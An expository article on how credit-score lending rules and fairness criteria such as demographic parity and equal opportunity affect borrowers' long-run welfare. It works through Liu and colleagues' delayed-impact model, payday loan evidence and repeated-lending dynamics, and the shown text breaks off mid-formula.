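# Predictive accuracy and long-run welfare in lending decisions

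## What is a lending rule accurate about?

A lending rule is the procedure a lender uses to decide who gets a loan and on what terms. Much consumer lending now relies on credit scores, which rank applicants by their predicted chance of repaying. Lenders usually judge a rule by how well its scores separated the people who repaid from those who did not, and by how much money the loans made. Neither test measures how the loan affected the borrower. A loan can pay for a van or a training course that raises someone's earnings for decades, or it can leave them with a debt they cannot keep up with and a record that shuts them out of cheap credit for years. Economists and computer scientists have therefore tried to work out when the most accurate and profitable rule is also good for borrowers.

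### From old loans to a score

Commercial scoring formulas are secret, but the US Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) fully describes a model that Fed staff built to imitate industry practice. They took the credit records of 301,536 people as of 30 June 2003, then drew the same people's records again on 31 December 2004. They used 312 summary facts from the first set as predictors, such as the age of a person's oldest account, and used the second set to determine who had paid.

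An account counted as bad if, during those 18 months, it fell at least 90 days behind or ended in bankruptcy, repossession, collection or a charge-off (the lender writing the debt off as a loss). Anyone with even one bad account counted as bad. Anyone with nothing worse than a single payment 30 days late counted as good, and the staff left out everyone in between. They then sorted people into three pools by the state of their files, divided each of the 312 facts into ranges where this helped to tell good payers from bad, and chose which facts to keep using a stepwise regression, which adds one predictor at a time. The fitted weights turn a new applicant's file into a number.

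FICO, the company behind the best-known US score, works the same way with snapshots 24 months apart. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* explains that only people who had some credit to repay between the two dates can enter the data. Nobody observes how a refused applicant would have repaid, a problem researchers call selective labels. About 20 percent of the people in the Federal Reserve sample had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts.

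According to VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* (2017), a credit score predicts whether a person will go 90 days or more past due on any obligation in the next 24 months. It is not designed to predict whether the person can afford the loan in question. These obligations include many that are not loans. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit, census and tax records for over 25 million Americans and found that young adults' most common serious delinquencies were phone, television and utility bills in collection, followed by medical bills. Student loans, credit cards, car loans and mortgages made up a much smaller share.

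### The cut-off and the break-even rate

To turn a ranking into decisions, a lender needs a cut-off, the score above which it approves an application. Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys mortgages from US lenders, required a minimum score of 620 in its automated system until November 2025. It then replaced that figure with a minimum standard based on the system's own evaluation of credit risk (*Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes*, 2025), so the system still has a cut-off, but on a different scale.

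Where should a profit-seeking lender put the line? Suppose a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4, and call the applicant's chance of repaying p. The expected gain is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4,

which is positive when p is above 0.8. That figure is the break-even repayment rate, the chance of repayment at which a loan neither gains nor loses money on average. In general it equals the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. It is high because a lender earns only interest when a loan goes well and can lose the sum it lent when the loan goes badly. If a default loses 10 instead of 4, the rate rises to about 0.91. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ran their lending simulations with both ratios.

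A lender who follows this rule will normally see far fewer than one in five loans default. The 0.8 applies to the marginal borrower, an applicant so close to the cut-off that a small change in the rule could reverse the decision. Most approved applicants are safer than the marginal borrower.

The sum also requires accurate probabilities. Among people with a predicted repayment chance of 0.8, about 80 in 100 must repay, and a score can rank people well without meeting this condition. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of exactly 650, Bakker and colleagues found that 61% of the Black borrowers fell seriously behind on a debt over the next four years, compared with 47% of the white borrowers.

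### Two groups under one cut-off

Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, and each applicant's chance of repaying is 0.9, 0.7 or 0.1. The lender knows these chances and approves anyone whose chance is above 0.8.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a 0.9 chance | 80 | 40 |
| Applicants with a 0.7 chance | 10 | 20 |
| Applicants with a 0.1 chance | 10 | 40 |
| Expected number who would repay | 80 | 54 |
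| Approved | 80 | 40 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 40% |
| Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% (72 of 80) | 67% (36 of 54) |

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the two groups at the same rate, while equal opportunity requires this only among the people in each group who would repay. The single cut-off fails both tests, but it comes closer to passing the second.

Suppose the lender keeps its Group 1 approvals unchanged and lends more in Group 2. Equal opportunity then requires 18 more approvals, all of applicants with a 0.7 chance of repaying. Each of these loans loses 0.5 on average, for a total loss of 9. Demographic parity requires 40 more approvals. Only the first 20 go to applicants with a 0.7 chance. The other 20 go to applicants who will nearly all default, at an expected loss of 3.5 each, which brings the total loss to 80.

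Neither criterion determines which group's approval rate has to change, though. The lender could also reach parity by refusing sound applicants in Group 1, which gives up only 0.5 per applicant. If the groups are equal in size, this is cheaper once the 0.7 applicants have run out. Lending all the way to the bottom of Group 2 would pay only if Group 1 were more than seven times as large. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that when the disadvantaged group is a small enough share of the population, demographic parity can push its approval rate arbitrarily close to the rate the other group would have had without the parity requirement.

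Meeting either criterion usually requires a separate cut-off for each group, which creates legal problems in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics, and lenders normally may not ask an applicant's race except for mortgages. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, report that higher courts generally expected plaintiffs to compare the approval rates of qualified applicants rather than those of all applicants. This test is closer to equal opportunity than to demographic parity, but it depends on whether applicants are qualified at the time of the decision, while equal opportunity depends on whether they would later repay.

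### Forms of preferential lending

Preferential lending means lending on easier terms to a chosen group or sector. Its forms differ mainly in who pays for loans that fall below the break-even rate.

- With a lower cut-off, the lender approves members of the group at, say, 0.7 and absorbs the expected losses or recovers them from other customers.
- Under a quota, a government obliges lenders to place a set share of their lending with the group, and they relax their standards there until they have filled it.
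- A subsidy pays the lender or cuts the borrower's interest. In the example above, a payment of 0.25 for every loan made lowers the break-even rate from 0.8 to 0.75.
- With a guarantee, a public body covers part of the loss on a default. Covering half of it lowers the break-even rate to 0.67, and also weakens the lender's reason to screen carefully.
- A reserved programme sets aside a pool of money for which only the group can apply, often with selection rules of its own.

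Whether any of these is worth its cost depends on how the extra loans affect borrowers, which a repayment score is not designed to estimate.

### Predicting repayment and estimating an effect

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, draw the distinction with two toy cases. Somebody who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, since umbrellas have no effect on the weather. Somebody who is thinking of paying for a rain dance in a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Write X₀ for the decision, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff. The value of changing the decision then has two parts:

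dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (at Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀.

The first term requires a prediction of Y, and the second requires an estimate of the decision's causal effect on Y. When someone decides whether to carry an umbrella, the second term is zero because the umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains. The first term is zero for a rain dance, since its only possible benefit is to cause rain.

Kleinberg and colleagues list lenders' judgements of creditworthiness among the umbrella problems, in which a decision requires only a prediction, as carrying an umbrella requires only a forecast of rain. That is about right for the lender's profit, which depends on how likely the borrower is to repay, although the size and price of a loan can themselves tip a borrower into default. For the borrower, the outcome of interest is later income or wealth, and changing it is often the whole point of the loan. The loan is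 then like a rain dance, which is useful only if it causes rain.

In dollar terms, a repaid loan in the earlier example earns the lender $500 and a default loses $2,000. Applicant A repays with probability 0.9 and uses the money to replace another lender's loan on identical terms. The lender expects to make $250, A's income does not change, and the other lender loses a customer. Applicant B repays with probability 0.75 and buys equipment. If the business goes well, B repays and ends up $3,000 better off. If it goes badly, B defaults and ends up $4,000 worse off, counting the damage to B's credit record. B's expected gain is 0.75 × $3,000 − 0.25 × $4,000 = $1,250, and the lender's expected loss is $125. The predictor ranks A first, although lending to B has a much larger expected benefit. The subsidy of 0.25 from the list above, which is $125 here, would be just enough to get B the loan.

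With these stakes, B's break-even rate is 4/7, or about 0.57. Borrowers whose chance of repaying is above that are better off on average with the loan. A lender with a cut-off at 0.8 therefore turns away everyone between 0.57 and 0.8, even though they would gain on average. But if the lender can seize enough collateral to cut its loss on a default from 4 to 1, its break-even rate drops to 0.5, and it will lend at a profit to people between 0.5 and 0.57, whom the loan makes poorer on average. An accurate score doesn't prevent this, and it helps the lender find these borrowers.

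Real borrowers do seem to differ this much. In *Big Loans to Small Businesses*, Bryan, Karlan and Osman (2024) ran an experiment with larger loans to small firms in Egypt. The average effect was small, but a machine-learning model using psychometric data on the owners identified one group whose profits rose substantially and another whose profits fell. The researchers concluded that existing lending practice misallocated a good deal of credit. They attributed part of the harm to over-optimistic owners who took on too much risk.

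Ranking people by effect is difficult in practice. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) reanalysed five randomised trials, including capital grants to very poor Indian households and smaller school classes in Tennessee. It compared helping the people with the worst predicted outcomes with helping those with the largest predicted effects. Targeting by predicted effect did clearly better when the model was given part of the outcomes in advance, which made its effect estimates accurate, but most of the trials had not collected enough information for estimates of that quality. None of the trials involved loans, and lenders usually favour people with the best predicted outcomes, not the worst. The finding that predicted risk left much of the variation in effects unexplained probably still applies to lending. *Machine Learning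 Who to Nudge* (2023), on an experiment with students renewing financial aid, similarly reports that prediction without an experiment could have led to a bad policy, and that combining the two brought sizeable gains.

### The two-year window and the fixed population

Even if a score did predict benefit, it would cover only the next 18 to 24 months. The data would count a loan to a shop that repays on time and closes in year five as a success. If a course doubles somebody's pay in year six, the data would include only the monthly repayments. Penalties can last much longer than the prediction window. The Federal Reserve notes that, by law, serious blemishes generally stay on a US credit record for seven to ten years. Bakker and colleagues sorted people in their twenties into fifths by their 2008 scores and found a gap of 134 points between the second and fourth fifths. Twelve years later, the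 gap was still 122 points. This persistence does not prove causation, since people who differ at 25 may simply go on differing.

The model-builder also treats the population as given, but a rule can be accurate every year about a population it has helped to shape. The Federal Reserve staff cautioned that their results for 2003–04 might not match those for another period, because credit use and economic conditions change. Lending is one cause of those changes. People who get loans acquire credit records, debts and sometimes assets, people who don't get them stay as they were or fall behind, and applicants learn which habits raise their scores.

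### What counts as welfare

Welfare here has four parts: income, wealth (what a person owns minus what they owe), consumption, and later access to credit. A loan can raise one part while lowering another. A mortgage can build wealth but reduce consumption for years, while a loan after a job loss can support consumption but reduce wealth. Adding up gains across people also requires a welfare weight, the value a policy places on one more dollar for a given person relative to others.

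Researchers often use the credit score as the outcome, since lenders already record it. Liu and colleagues measure the effect of lending on a group by the average change in its members' scores. In their simulations, a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default subtracts 150, so a loan raises the borrower's score on average when the chance of repayment is above two thirds. They say many of their results also hold for a more abstract measure of well-being.

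A credit score is a poor stand-in for income, which scoring models do not use. *Are Income and Credit Scores Highly Correlated?* (Beer, Ionescu and Li, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.27 between scores and household income for about 215,000 US consumers, or 0.29 with the logarithm of income. A few facts from a person's credit history explained 79.6% of the variation in scores, and adding income raised that to 80.0%. A person's score can rise when they skip meals to clear a debt, and may not rise at all when they double their income without borrowing.

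The score is a better measure of later access to credit, because lenders act on it. Bakker and colleagues found that groups with lower scores carried smaller balances even though they applied for credit more often. In surveys, members of these groups said they were less able to cover an unexpected expense, and they relied more on payday loans and pawn shops.

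## How can one round of lending help or harm a group?

The simplest way to study a lending rule's effect on a group is to follow the group's credit scores through one round of loans. In a model that Liu and colleagues built in 2018, a lender sets its cut-offs, some people get loans, and their scores rise or fall as they repay or default. The researchers found that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. The result depends on the lender's costs, the spread of scores within each group and the relative sizes of the groups.

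### The model

Of the two groups, Group 2 is disadvantaged. A share π₂(x) of Group 2 has score x, and the lender approves each of these people with probability τ₂(x). Someone with score x repays with probability ρ(x), which rises with the score. In the theory, this probability depends only on the score, so two people with the same score are equally good risks whatever their group.

A repaid loan earns the lender u₊, and a default brings u₋, which is negative. The expected profit on a loan at score x is

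u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x)).

The borrower's score changes by c₊ after repayment and by c₋, again negative, after a default. The expected change therefore has the same form:

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

The lender's total profit adds up u(x) over everyone who gets a loan. The effect on Group 2 is the average change in its members' scores,

Δμ₂ = Σ π₂(x) τ₂(x) Δ(x),

where the sum runs over all possible scores. People who get no loan add nothing to it.

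In the simulation, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting. If ρ is the probability of repayment, the expected change is 225ρ − 150 points, which is positive when ρ is above 2/3. A lender that loses 4 on a default for every 1 it earns on a repayment has an expected profit of 5ρ − 4, so it makes money on average only when ρ is above 0.8.

| Chance of repaying | Lender's expected profit | Expected change in score |
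|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | +30 |
| 0.7 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 2/3 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −37.5 |
| 0.1 | −3.5 | −127.5 |

When a borrower's probability of repaying is between 2/3 and 0.8, a loan on average loses the lender money but raises the borrower's score. Below 2/3, the lender loses even more on average, and the borrower's score tends to fall.

The model covers only one round, and Liu and colleagues give two reasons for this. The designer of a lending rule usually knows when it will be reviewed, and over longer periods changes in the wider economy may outweigh the rule's effects. *Delayed Impact* has since become a standard example in research on longer time horizons. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), for instance, reformulates it as a case of performative prediction, in which using a model changes the population it predicts.

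### The outcome curve

In the earlier example of two groups of 100 applicants, Group 2 has 40 people with a 0.9 chance of repaying, 20 with a 0.7 chance and 40 with a 0.1 chance. A lender who maximises profit approves only the 40 with a 0.9 chance, whose expected gains total 40 × 52.5 = 2,100 points, or 21 points per member of the group. Suppose the lender keeps its 80 approvals in Group 1 unchanged and meets each fairness criterion by lending more in Group 2.

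| Rule | Loans to Group 2 | Lender's profit on Group 2 | Average change in Group 2's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 40 | +20 | +21 |
| Equal opportunity | 58 | +11 | +22.4 |
| Best for the group's average score | 60 | +10 | +22.5 |
| Demographic parity | 80 | −60 | −3 |

The outcome curve plots the last column against the share of the group that gets loans. Its slope is the expected score change of the marginal borrower. The lender approves the highest scores first, so each new borrower is slightly less likely to repay than the one before, and the slope falls as lending expands. The curve rises while the marginal borrower's chance of repaying is above 2/3, peaks when that chance reaches 2/3, and then falls.

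Liu and colleagues say a lending rule causes active harm if the group's average score falls. It causes relative harm if the group does worse than it would under a profit-maximising lender, even if its average still rises. On the example curve, approval rates between 40% and about 61% leave the group better off than profit maximisation would. Between about 61% and 78%, the group's average rises by less than the 21 points it would gain under profit maximisation, which is relative harm. Above about 78%, the average falls, which is active harm. Rates below 40% also cause relative harm, because the lender turns away people whose scores would have risen.

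For any given number of loans, lending to the people with the highest scores is best for both the lender's profit and the group's average outcome, assuming that the chance of repaying determines both profit and benefit. Only the best number of loans can differ between the lender and the group. Bryan and colleagues' Egyptian experiment suggests that this assumption is too simple for real borrowers, since some of the business owners who got larger loans gained a lot and others lost.

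### Why profit maximisation does no active harm

Liu and colleagues assume that the lender is stricter than the borrower's interest requires, so any loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's score on average. With these formulas, that means the lender's loss ratio (here 4) must be larger than the ratio of the score penalty to the score gain (here 2). The usual justification is that a lender risks the whole sum to earn only the interest. Since a profit-maximising lender makes only loans with positive expected profit, the group's total expected score change is also positive.

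This guarantee is fairly weak. It rules out a fall in the average score, but the lender still refuses everyone between 2/3 and 0.8, whose scores would have risen. Under the assumption, a profit-maximising lender never lends past the peak of the curve and usually stops short of it. A fairness criterion that increases lending can therefore help the group, but it can also push lending past the peak.

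### Why demographic parity can lend too much

A lender can reach demographic parity by making risky loans in Group 2 or by refusing good customers in Group 1, and it chooses whichever costs less. If Group 2 is small, the lender will accept very bad loans there.

In the example, the effect on Group 2 depends on how much larger Group 1 is:

- If Group 1 is the smaller group, the cheapest common rate is 40%. Group 2 gets nothing extra, and sound applicants in Group 1 lose their loans.
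- If Group 1 is between one and seven times as large, the rate is 60%, which happens to be the best possible outcome for Group 2.
- If Group 1 is more than seven times as large, the rate is 80%, and Group 2's average score falls by 3 points.

In all three cases, Group 2 has the same members, and a loan would affect each of them in the same way. Whether parity helps them depends on the size of the other group.

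### Why equal opportunity can lend too little

Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay, so people who are unlikely to repay have less effect on it. It therefore often leads to less lending to the lower-scoring group than demographic parity does. Liu and colleagues prove this for groups whose scores have the same distribution except that one is shifted down, provided that lending to everyone above the lower group's average would raise its scores. Under these conditions, demographic parity causes active harm for some group sizes where equal opportunity brings an improvement, and whenever demographic parity brings an improvement, equal opportunity does too. They also found settings where equal opportunity leads to more lending than demographic parity, and others where it leads to so much lending that it causes active harm.

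Equal opportunity can also lead the lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. Liu and colleagues give an example, restated here with 1,000 people in each group. In the lower-scoring group, 800 people have a 5/6 chance of repaying and 200 have a 1/6 chance. In the higher-scoring group, 900 have a 5/6 chance and 100 have a 1/2 chance. The lender breaks even on a borrower with a 2/3 chance of repaying, so for profit alone it approves the 800 and the 900.

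The lender approves 95.2% of the roughly 700 people in the lower group who would repay, but only 93.8% of the 800 in the higher group. Although the lower group is worse off by any ordinary standard, its approval rate among repayers is higher because its weak applicants are so unlikely to repay that few repayers are among them. By the test of equal opportunity, the lender is therefore treating the *higher* group unfairly. It can fix this by approving about 24 more people in the higher group, which reduces its profit by about 12 units, or by refusing 12 or 13 sound applicants in the lower group, which reduces it by about 6. A profit-seeking lender chooses the refusals, which deny the lower group loans that would have raised its scores.

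Demographic parity cannot reduce approvals for the group that starts with the lower approval rate. A regulator who fears too little lending may therefore reasonably prefer a different criterion from one who fears too much, and neither can choose well without knowing how scores are spread within each group.

### The 2003 scores

To see which of these cases is realistic, Liu and colleagues ran the model on the TransUnion scores of the 301,536 people whose records the Federal Reserve staff had used. They compared Black borrowers, set at 18% of the population, with non-Hispanic white borrowers, set at 82%. They let the chance of repaying at a given score differ between the groups, because it did in the data.

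At a loss ratio of 4, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while profit maximisation and equal opportunity raised it by similar amounts. At a loss ratio of 10, none of the three rules caused active harm. A lender facing that ratio needs a repayment chance of about 0.91, so it approves fewer white applicants. It also loses far more on each weak loan it adds to equalise approval rates, so under demographic parity it chooses a lower common approval rate. Repayment and default still change a borrower's score by the same amounts, so borrowers with a repayment chance above 2/3 still gain on average. As a result, there are many more people whom the lender would refuse but a loan would help.

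The scores and repayment rates are real, but the researchers chose the 75 and 150 points. Nobody in the data got or lost a loan because of these rules. The simulation shows that over-lending can cause harm without unusual distributions, and that a change in the lender's costs alone can remove that harm.

Jorgensen, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Supposedly Fair Classification Systems and Their Impacts*, replaced the ideal lender with software that practitioners use. They drew 100,000 artificial applicants from the same data, trained four standard classifiers to predict repayment, and applied five fairness criteria with each of two common algorithms. They kept the score changes of +75 for repayment and −150 for default. Without any fairness criterion, three of the classifiers raised the Black group's average score by 6 to 7.5 points and the fourth left it unchanged, while the white group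 gained 37 to 39. Under demographic parity, the Black group's average fell by 23 to 39 points. Equal opportunity lowered the group's average in seven runs out of eight, by up to 17 points. Error rate parity, which requires the model to be wrong equally often in both groups, was the only criterion that never lowered the group's average, and it improved little on the best result without any criterion.

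Equal opportunity probably did so much worse here because the classifiers were built to maximise accuracy. A standard classifier treats a wrong approval and a wrong refusal as equally bad, so it approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay. Its cut-off is a repayment probability of about 0.5, well below the 0.8 used by a lender with a loss ratio of 4 and also below the 2/3 at which borrowers start to gain. This rule makes some harmful loans even without a fairness criterion, and a criterion that calls for more lending adds to them. Under these costs, maximising accuracy is worse for weak borrowers than maximising profit.

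### Is a refusal harmless?

In the model, people who are refused a loan keep the same credit score. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, point out that a refusal may cause further financial trouble, and that the lender in the model bears no cost for turning away somebody who would have repaid. *FairSense* (2025) describes one way a refusal could lower a score. The applicant tries other lenders, whose formal checks of the credit file reduce the score.

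Liu and colleagues anticipated some of this. They accept that a refused application can lower a score, but say a default lowers it much more. They also argue that the model does reflect refusals, as a widening gap between groups. This is true in the example, where profit maximisation raises Group 1's score by 42 points and Group 2's by 21, widening the gap by 21 points. But even the best possible approval rate for Group 2 would widen the gap by 19.5 points.

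Their third reply is a formula that accounts for the effect of refusals. It subtracts that effect from the effect of a loan, then shifts the whole outcome curve down by the harm that refusing everyone would do. Suppose that each refusal lowers the applicant's score by 15 points. A loan is then better than a refusal whenever the chance of repaying is above 0.6, instead of 2/3. Group 2's average now falls by 15 if nobody gets a loan, rises by 12 under profit maximisation, rises by 16.5 at an approval rate of 60%, and falls by 6 under parity at 80%. Parity still harms the group, but less than no lending would.

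Liu and colleagues say their results carry over unchanged as long as profit maximisation still leaves the group's average no lower than before. In the example, that is true until a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 35 points. At 60 points, parity at 80% and profit maximisation are equally bad for Group 2. Defending the 80% rate on these grounds therefore requires believing that a refusal does at least 40% as much damage as a default. That seems implausible if the damage is a few credit checks. It may well be true for a family that loses a home or a business because it was refused the loan, but in that case a score is the wrong thing to measure.

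### A score in place of welfare

Liu and colleagues allow Δ to stand for well-being instead of a score, but their results still require people with higher scores to gain more from a loan, as they do when Δ is a score change. A borrower with a high score and a safe income, for example, may gain nothing from a loan that only replaces one lender with another. If people with higher scores don't gain more, lending to them first is no longer best for the group, and the outcome curve can rise and fall more than once.

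The effect on the group also depends on the size of the penalty for default. If a default lowered a borrower's score by 300 points instead of 150, the borrower would need a 0.8 chance of repaying to break even, the same as the lender. Profit maximisation would then be the best rule for the group, and any loans beyond those it allows would do harm. Someone who loses a car, and then the job they drove to, may have suffered a loss at least that large relative to the benefit of repaying, even if their credit score doesn't reflect it.

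An average also doesn't show how gains and losses are spread within a group. At Group 2's best approval rate, the lender makes 60 loans. About 50 people repay and gain 75 points each, and about 10 default and lose 150 each. The group gains an average of 22.5 points, but about one borrower in six ends up with a badly damaged record. Liu and colleagues leave the spread of outcomes and the effects on individuals to later research.

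### When the lender is less strict than it should be

The assumption that protects borrowers from a profit-maximising lender is that the lender loses more from a default, relative to its gain from repayment, than they do. If a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, the assumption fails when a default costs the lender less than twice what a repaid loan earns. Good collateral can bring this about by reducing the lender's loss, and a high price for the loan does so by increasing its gain.

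*How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?* (Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, 2018) reports that the average British payday loan in 2012 and 2013 was £260 for 17 days, at an annual rate of around 500%, which is a charge of about £60. On a single loan the lender stands to lose £260 or gain £60, so the break-even repayment rate is 0.81, about the same as in the main example. But customers took six loans a year on average. A customer who repays all six brings in about £360, against £260 lost on one who defaults at once, so the break-even rate drops to 0.42. This calculation leaves out the lender's running costs and any money it recovers, so the true figure was higher. Still, a customer with an even chance of repaying could plausibly have been profitable, and in Liu and colleagues' model a loan lowers that person's score by 37.5 points on average.

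Gathergood and colleagues checked what happened to such borrowers, using records of about 99% of UK payday loans matched to credit files. For eleven large lenders, they also had the credit scores and cut-offs. They compared first-time applicants just above a lender's cut-off with those just below it. The two groups were much the same, except that fewer applicants below the cut-off got a loan. For two or three months, the loans slightly reduced missed payments and similar trouble, but the effect then reversed for the rest of the year. Borrowers defaulted more, including on their other debts, and exceeded their overdraft limits more often. They also took on additional credit.

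These lenders had gone past the peak of the outcome curve. The comparison covers only marginal borrowers, so it measures the curve's slope at the lenders' approval rate, not its height, and doesn't establish that payday borrowers as a whole were worse off. In a cruder comparison across all applicants in the same data, the damage was smaller for people with higher scores. Some borrowers may also have needed the cash urgently enough to justify a worse year afterwards.

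The choice of outcome matters here too, because the marginal payday loan might have looked harmless if judged by credit scores alone. Gathergood and colleagues cite two US studies that found no significant effect of payday loans on credit scores. They also cite a study of one British lender in which applying for a loan lowered people's scores, but getting the loan made no further difference.

If a high price makes lenders too lax, a price cap should make them stricter. Halving the charge in the example above, to £30 a loan, would raise the break-even rate from 0.42 to about 0.59. Britain capped the price of payday loans in January 2015, and the University of Nottingham's *Society and communities* page reports that the default rate then fell from 14% to 4%. This is the direction the model predicts, but the fall cannot all be attributed to the cap, because the Financial Conduct Authority, which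 set it, also limited rollovers and enforced affordability checks more strictly.

### Scores that are too low or too high

The results so far assume that the lender knows everyone's true chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues show that if it instead systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's chances, it lends less to that group under profit maximisation and demographic parity, and, with one further condition, under equal opportunity. Because profit maximisation then approves fewer people in the group, a wider range of approval rates improves on it.

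If the lender in the example mistakes half of Group 2's best applicants for 0.7 risks, it makes 20 loans instead of 40, and the group gains 10.5 points instead of 21. Any approval rate between 20% and about 69% would improve on that result, whereas without the mistake the range is 40% to 61%. The approval rate at which active harm begins stays the same, because it depends on people's real chances of repaying. Underestimation therefore strengthens the case for a fairness criterion, but an 80% approval rate is still not safe.

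Lenders do not necessarily underestimate disadvantaged groups' chances of repaying, and for Black Americans the evidence on credit scores suggests the opposite. Bakker and colleagues found that Black borrowers with a score of 650 fell seriously behind more often than white borrowers with the same score. A lender who reads that score the same way for everyone will overestimate the Black borrowers' chances of repaying. Lenders may more often underestimate people whose credit files record few of the payments they have made.

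Creager and colleagues simulated an extreme form of overestimation, in which a well-meaning credit bureau raises every score below 600 to 600. More applicants from the minority group then qualified for loans. Where the bank's cut-off for that group was below 600, the group's average outcome got worse because the bank was lending to people who were unlikely to repay despite their raised scores. The harm was greater under demographic parity, which obliges the bank to approve more of these applicants, than under equal opportunity.

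### Aiming at the outcome directly

Both fairness criteria are meant to help a group by equalising some approval rate, and both can fail to do so. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average change in score instead, without comparing it with the other group. The lender, or a regulator, first decides how much profit to give up. The solution is again a cut-off. The lender approves borrowers in ranked order until their chance of repaying falls to 2/3 or the profit budget runs out.

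In the example, a budget of 5 pays for ten extra loans to people with a 0.7 chance of repaying and raises the group's gain from 21 to 21.75 points. A budget of 10 pays for all twenty and raises the gain to its maximum of 22.5. A budget of 80, the cost of demographic parity, doesn't increase the gain further, and the lender keeps the other 70. The gains are small because these people's chances of repaying are so close to 2/3. A group with many members just below the lender's cut-off would gain much more.

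A regulator can sometimes reach the same point by fining the lender for each percentage point of difference between the groups' approval rates, instead of requiring equal rates. If Group 1 has 1,000 members and Group 2 has 100, any fine between 0.5 and 3.5 per point makes the lender approve exactly 60% of Group 2. A larger fine makes it issue the harmful loans too. But the regulator would need to know the outcome curve to set the fine, and if it knew the curve, it could target the outcome directly.

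*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) extends the idea to cases where the lender can only estimate profit and welfare. Each applicant gets a predicted value for both, and the policy trades one off against the other. If 30 points of score are worth as much as 1 unit of profit, the lender should approve anyone for whom (5ρ − 4) + (225ρ − 150)/30 is positive, which puts the cut-off at 0.72. The cut-off never falls below 2/3, however much weight welfare gets. With separate predictions, a lender can also favour a riskier applicant who has more to gain, which is impossible when one score determines both predictions. The paper bounds how far the policy can go wrong in terms of the errors in the two predictions, but notes that much of the difficulty now lies in defining and predicting welfare.

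A fairer rule may cost the lender less than a one-round budget implies. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, adapt the same score changes and find that such a rule can end up costing the lender less once borrowers return with better scores. The main danger for the group is an inaccurate outcome model. Creager and colleagues ran an equal-opportunity lender for several rounds using one pooled repayment curve for two groups that had different ones. The groups' scores drifted much further from what they should have been, but the lender's profit hardly changed, so a bank that watched only its own accounts would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

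## What happens when the same rule is applied repeatedly?

A lender that sets a cut-off this year will probably use a similar one next year, when some applicants will already have borrowed, defaulted or been refused under this year's. Small effects can then build up, and a group that loses ground in the first round may regain it later. Researchers who model this process roughly agree on when a loan is profitable, but they disagree about who ends up better off because they make very different assumptions about how a default or refusal affects the applicant.

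### Stable rules and best rules

Perdomo and colleagues set out the general theory of performative prediction in 2020. Here, D(θ) is the population that results when a lender uses rule θ, and L(θ; D) is the lender's loss when it applies rule θ to population D.

- A rule θ is stable if L(θ; D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′; D(θ)) for every other rule θ′.
- A rule θ is optimal if L(θ; D(θ)) ≤ L(θ′; D(θ′)) for every other rule θ′.

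A stable rule is the best one for the population it has produced, so a lender that retrains on fresh data gets the same rule again. An optimal rule performs at least as well on the population it produces as any other rule would on the population it would produce.

Suppose everyone applies for a loan twice. First-time applicants have a 0.78 chance of repaying. Getting the first loan raises their chance of repaying the second to 0.86, while a refusal leaves it at 0.78. As before, a repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4, so the lender breaks even when the chance of repayment is 0.8. A lender that approves everyone loses an average of 0.1 on each first loan and earns an average of 0.3 on each second loan, for a profit of 0.2 per person.

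According to its records, however, the lender loses money on first-time applicants. When it retrains, it sets the cut-off at 0.8 and refuses them. They reapply without having had a loan, so their chance of repaying is still 0.78, and the lender refuses them again. It now earns nothing, and each retraining produces the same cut-off because everyone who applies has a 0.78 chance of repaying. The rule is stable and its predictions are correct, but approving everyone would be better for the lender and would make the borrowers more creditworthy.

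### Why tests on past applicants mislead

Lenders usually test a new rule by applying it to the records of past applicants. This leaves out any effect the rule may have on future applicants. In the example, a lender using this test would reject the more profitable rule because the test would include the loss on first loans but not the gain on second ones.

A rule can also pass a static test and still do harm over time. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that D'Amour and colleagues published in 2020. Analysing a single step failed to predict the long-run result, even in a simple lending model with two groups and a fixed pool of applicants. A lender that met equal opportunity in its decisions harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while a profit-maximising lender did not, so anyone who checked only approval rates would have preferred the harmful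 lender.

### From early harm to a better long-run state

A policy can also look harmful at first and turn out well. Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, followed two groups through repeated rounds of lending until each group's average chance of repaying settled down. They describe the spread of chances within a group with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After each round, the curve keeps its shape parameter and gets a new average:

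next average = β × (share approved) × (average chance among the approved) + ν × (share refused).

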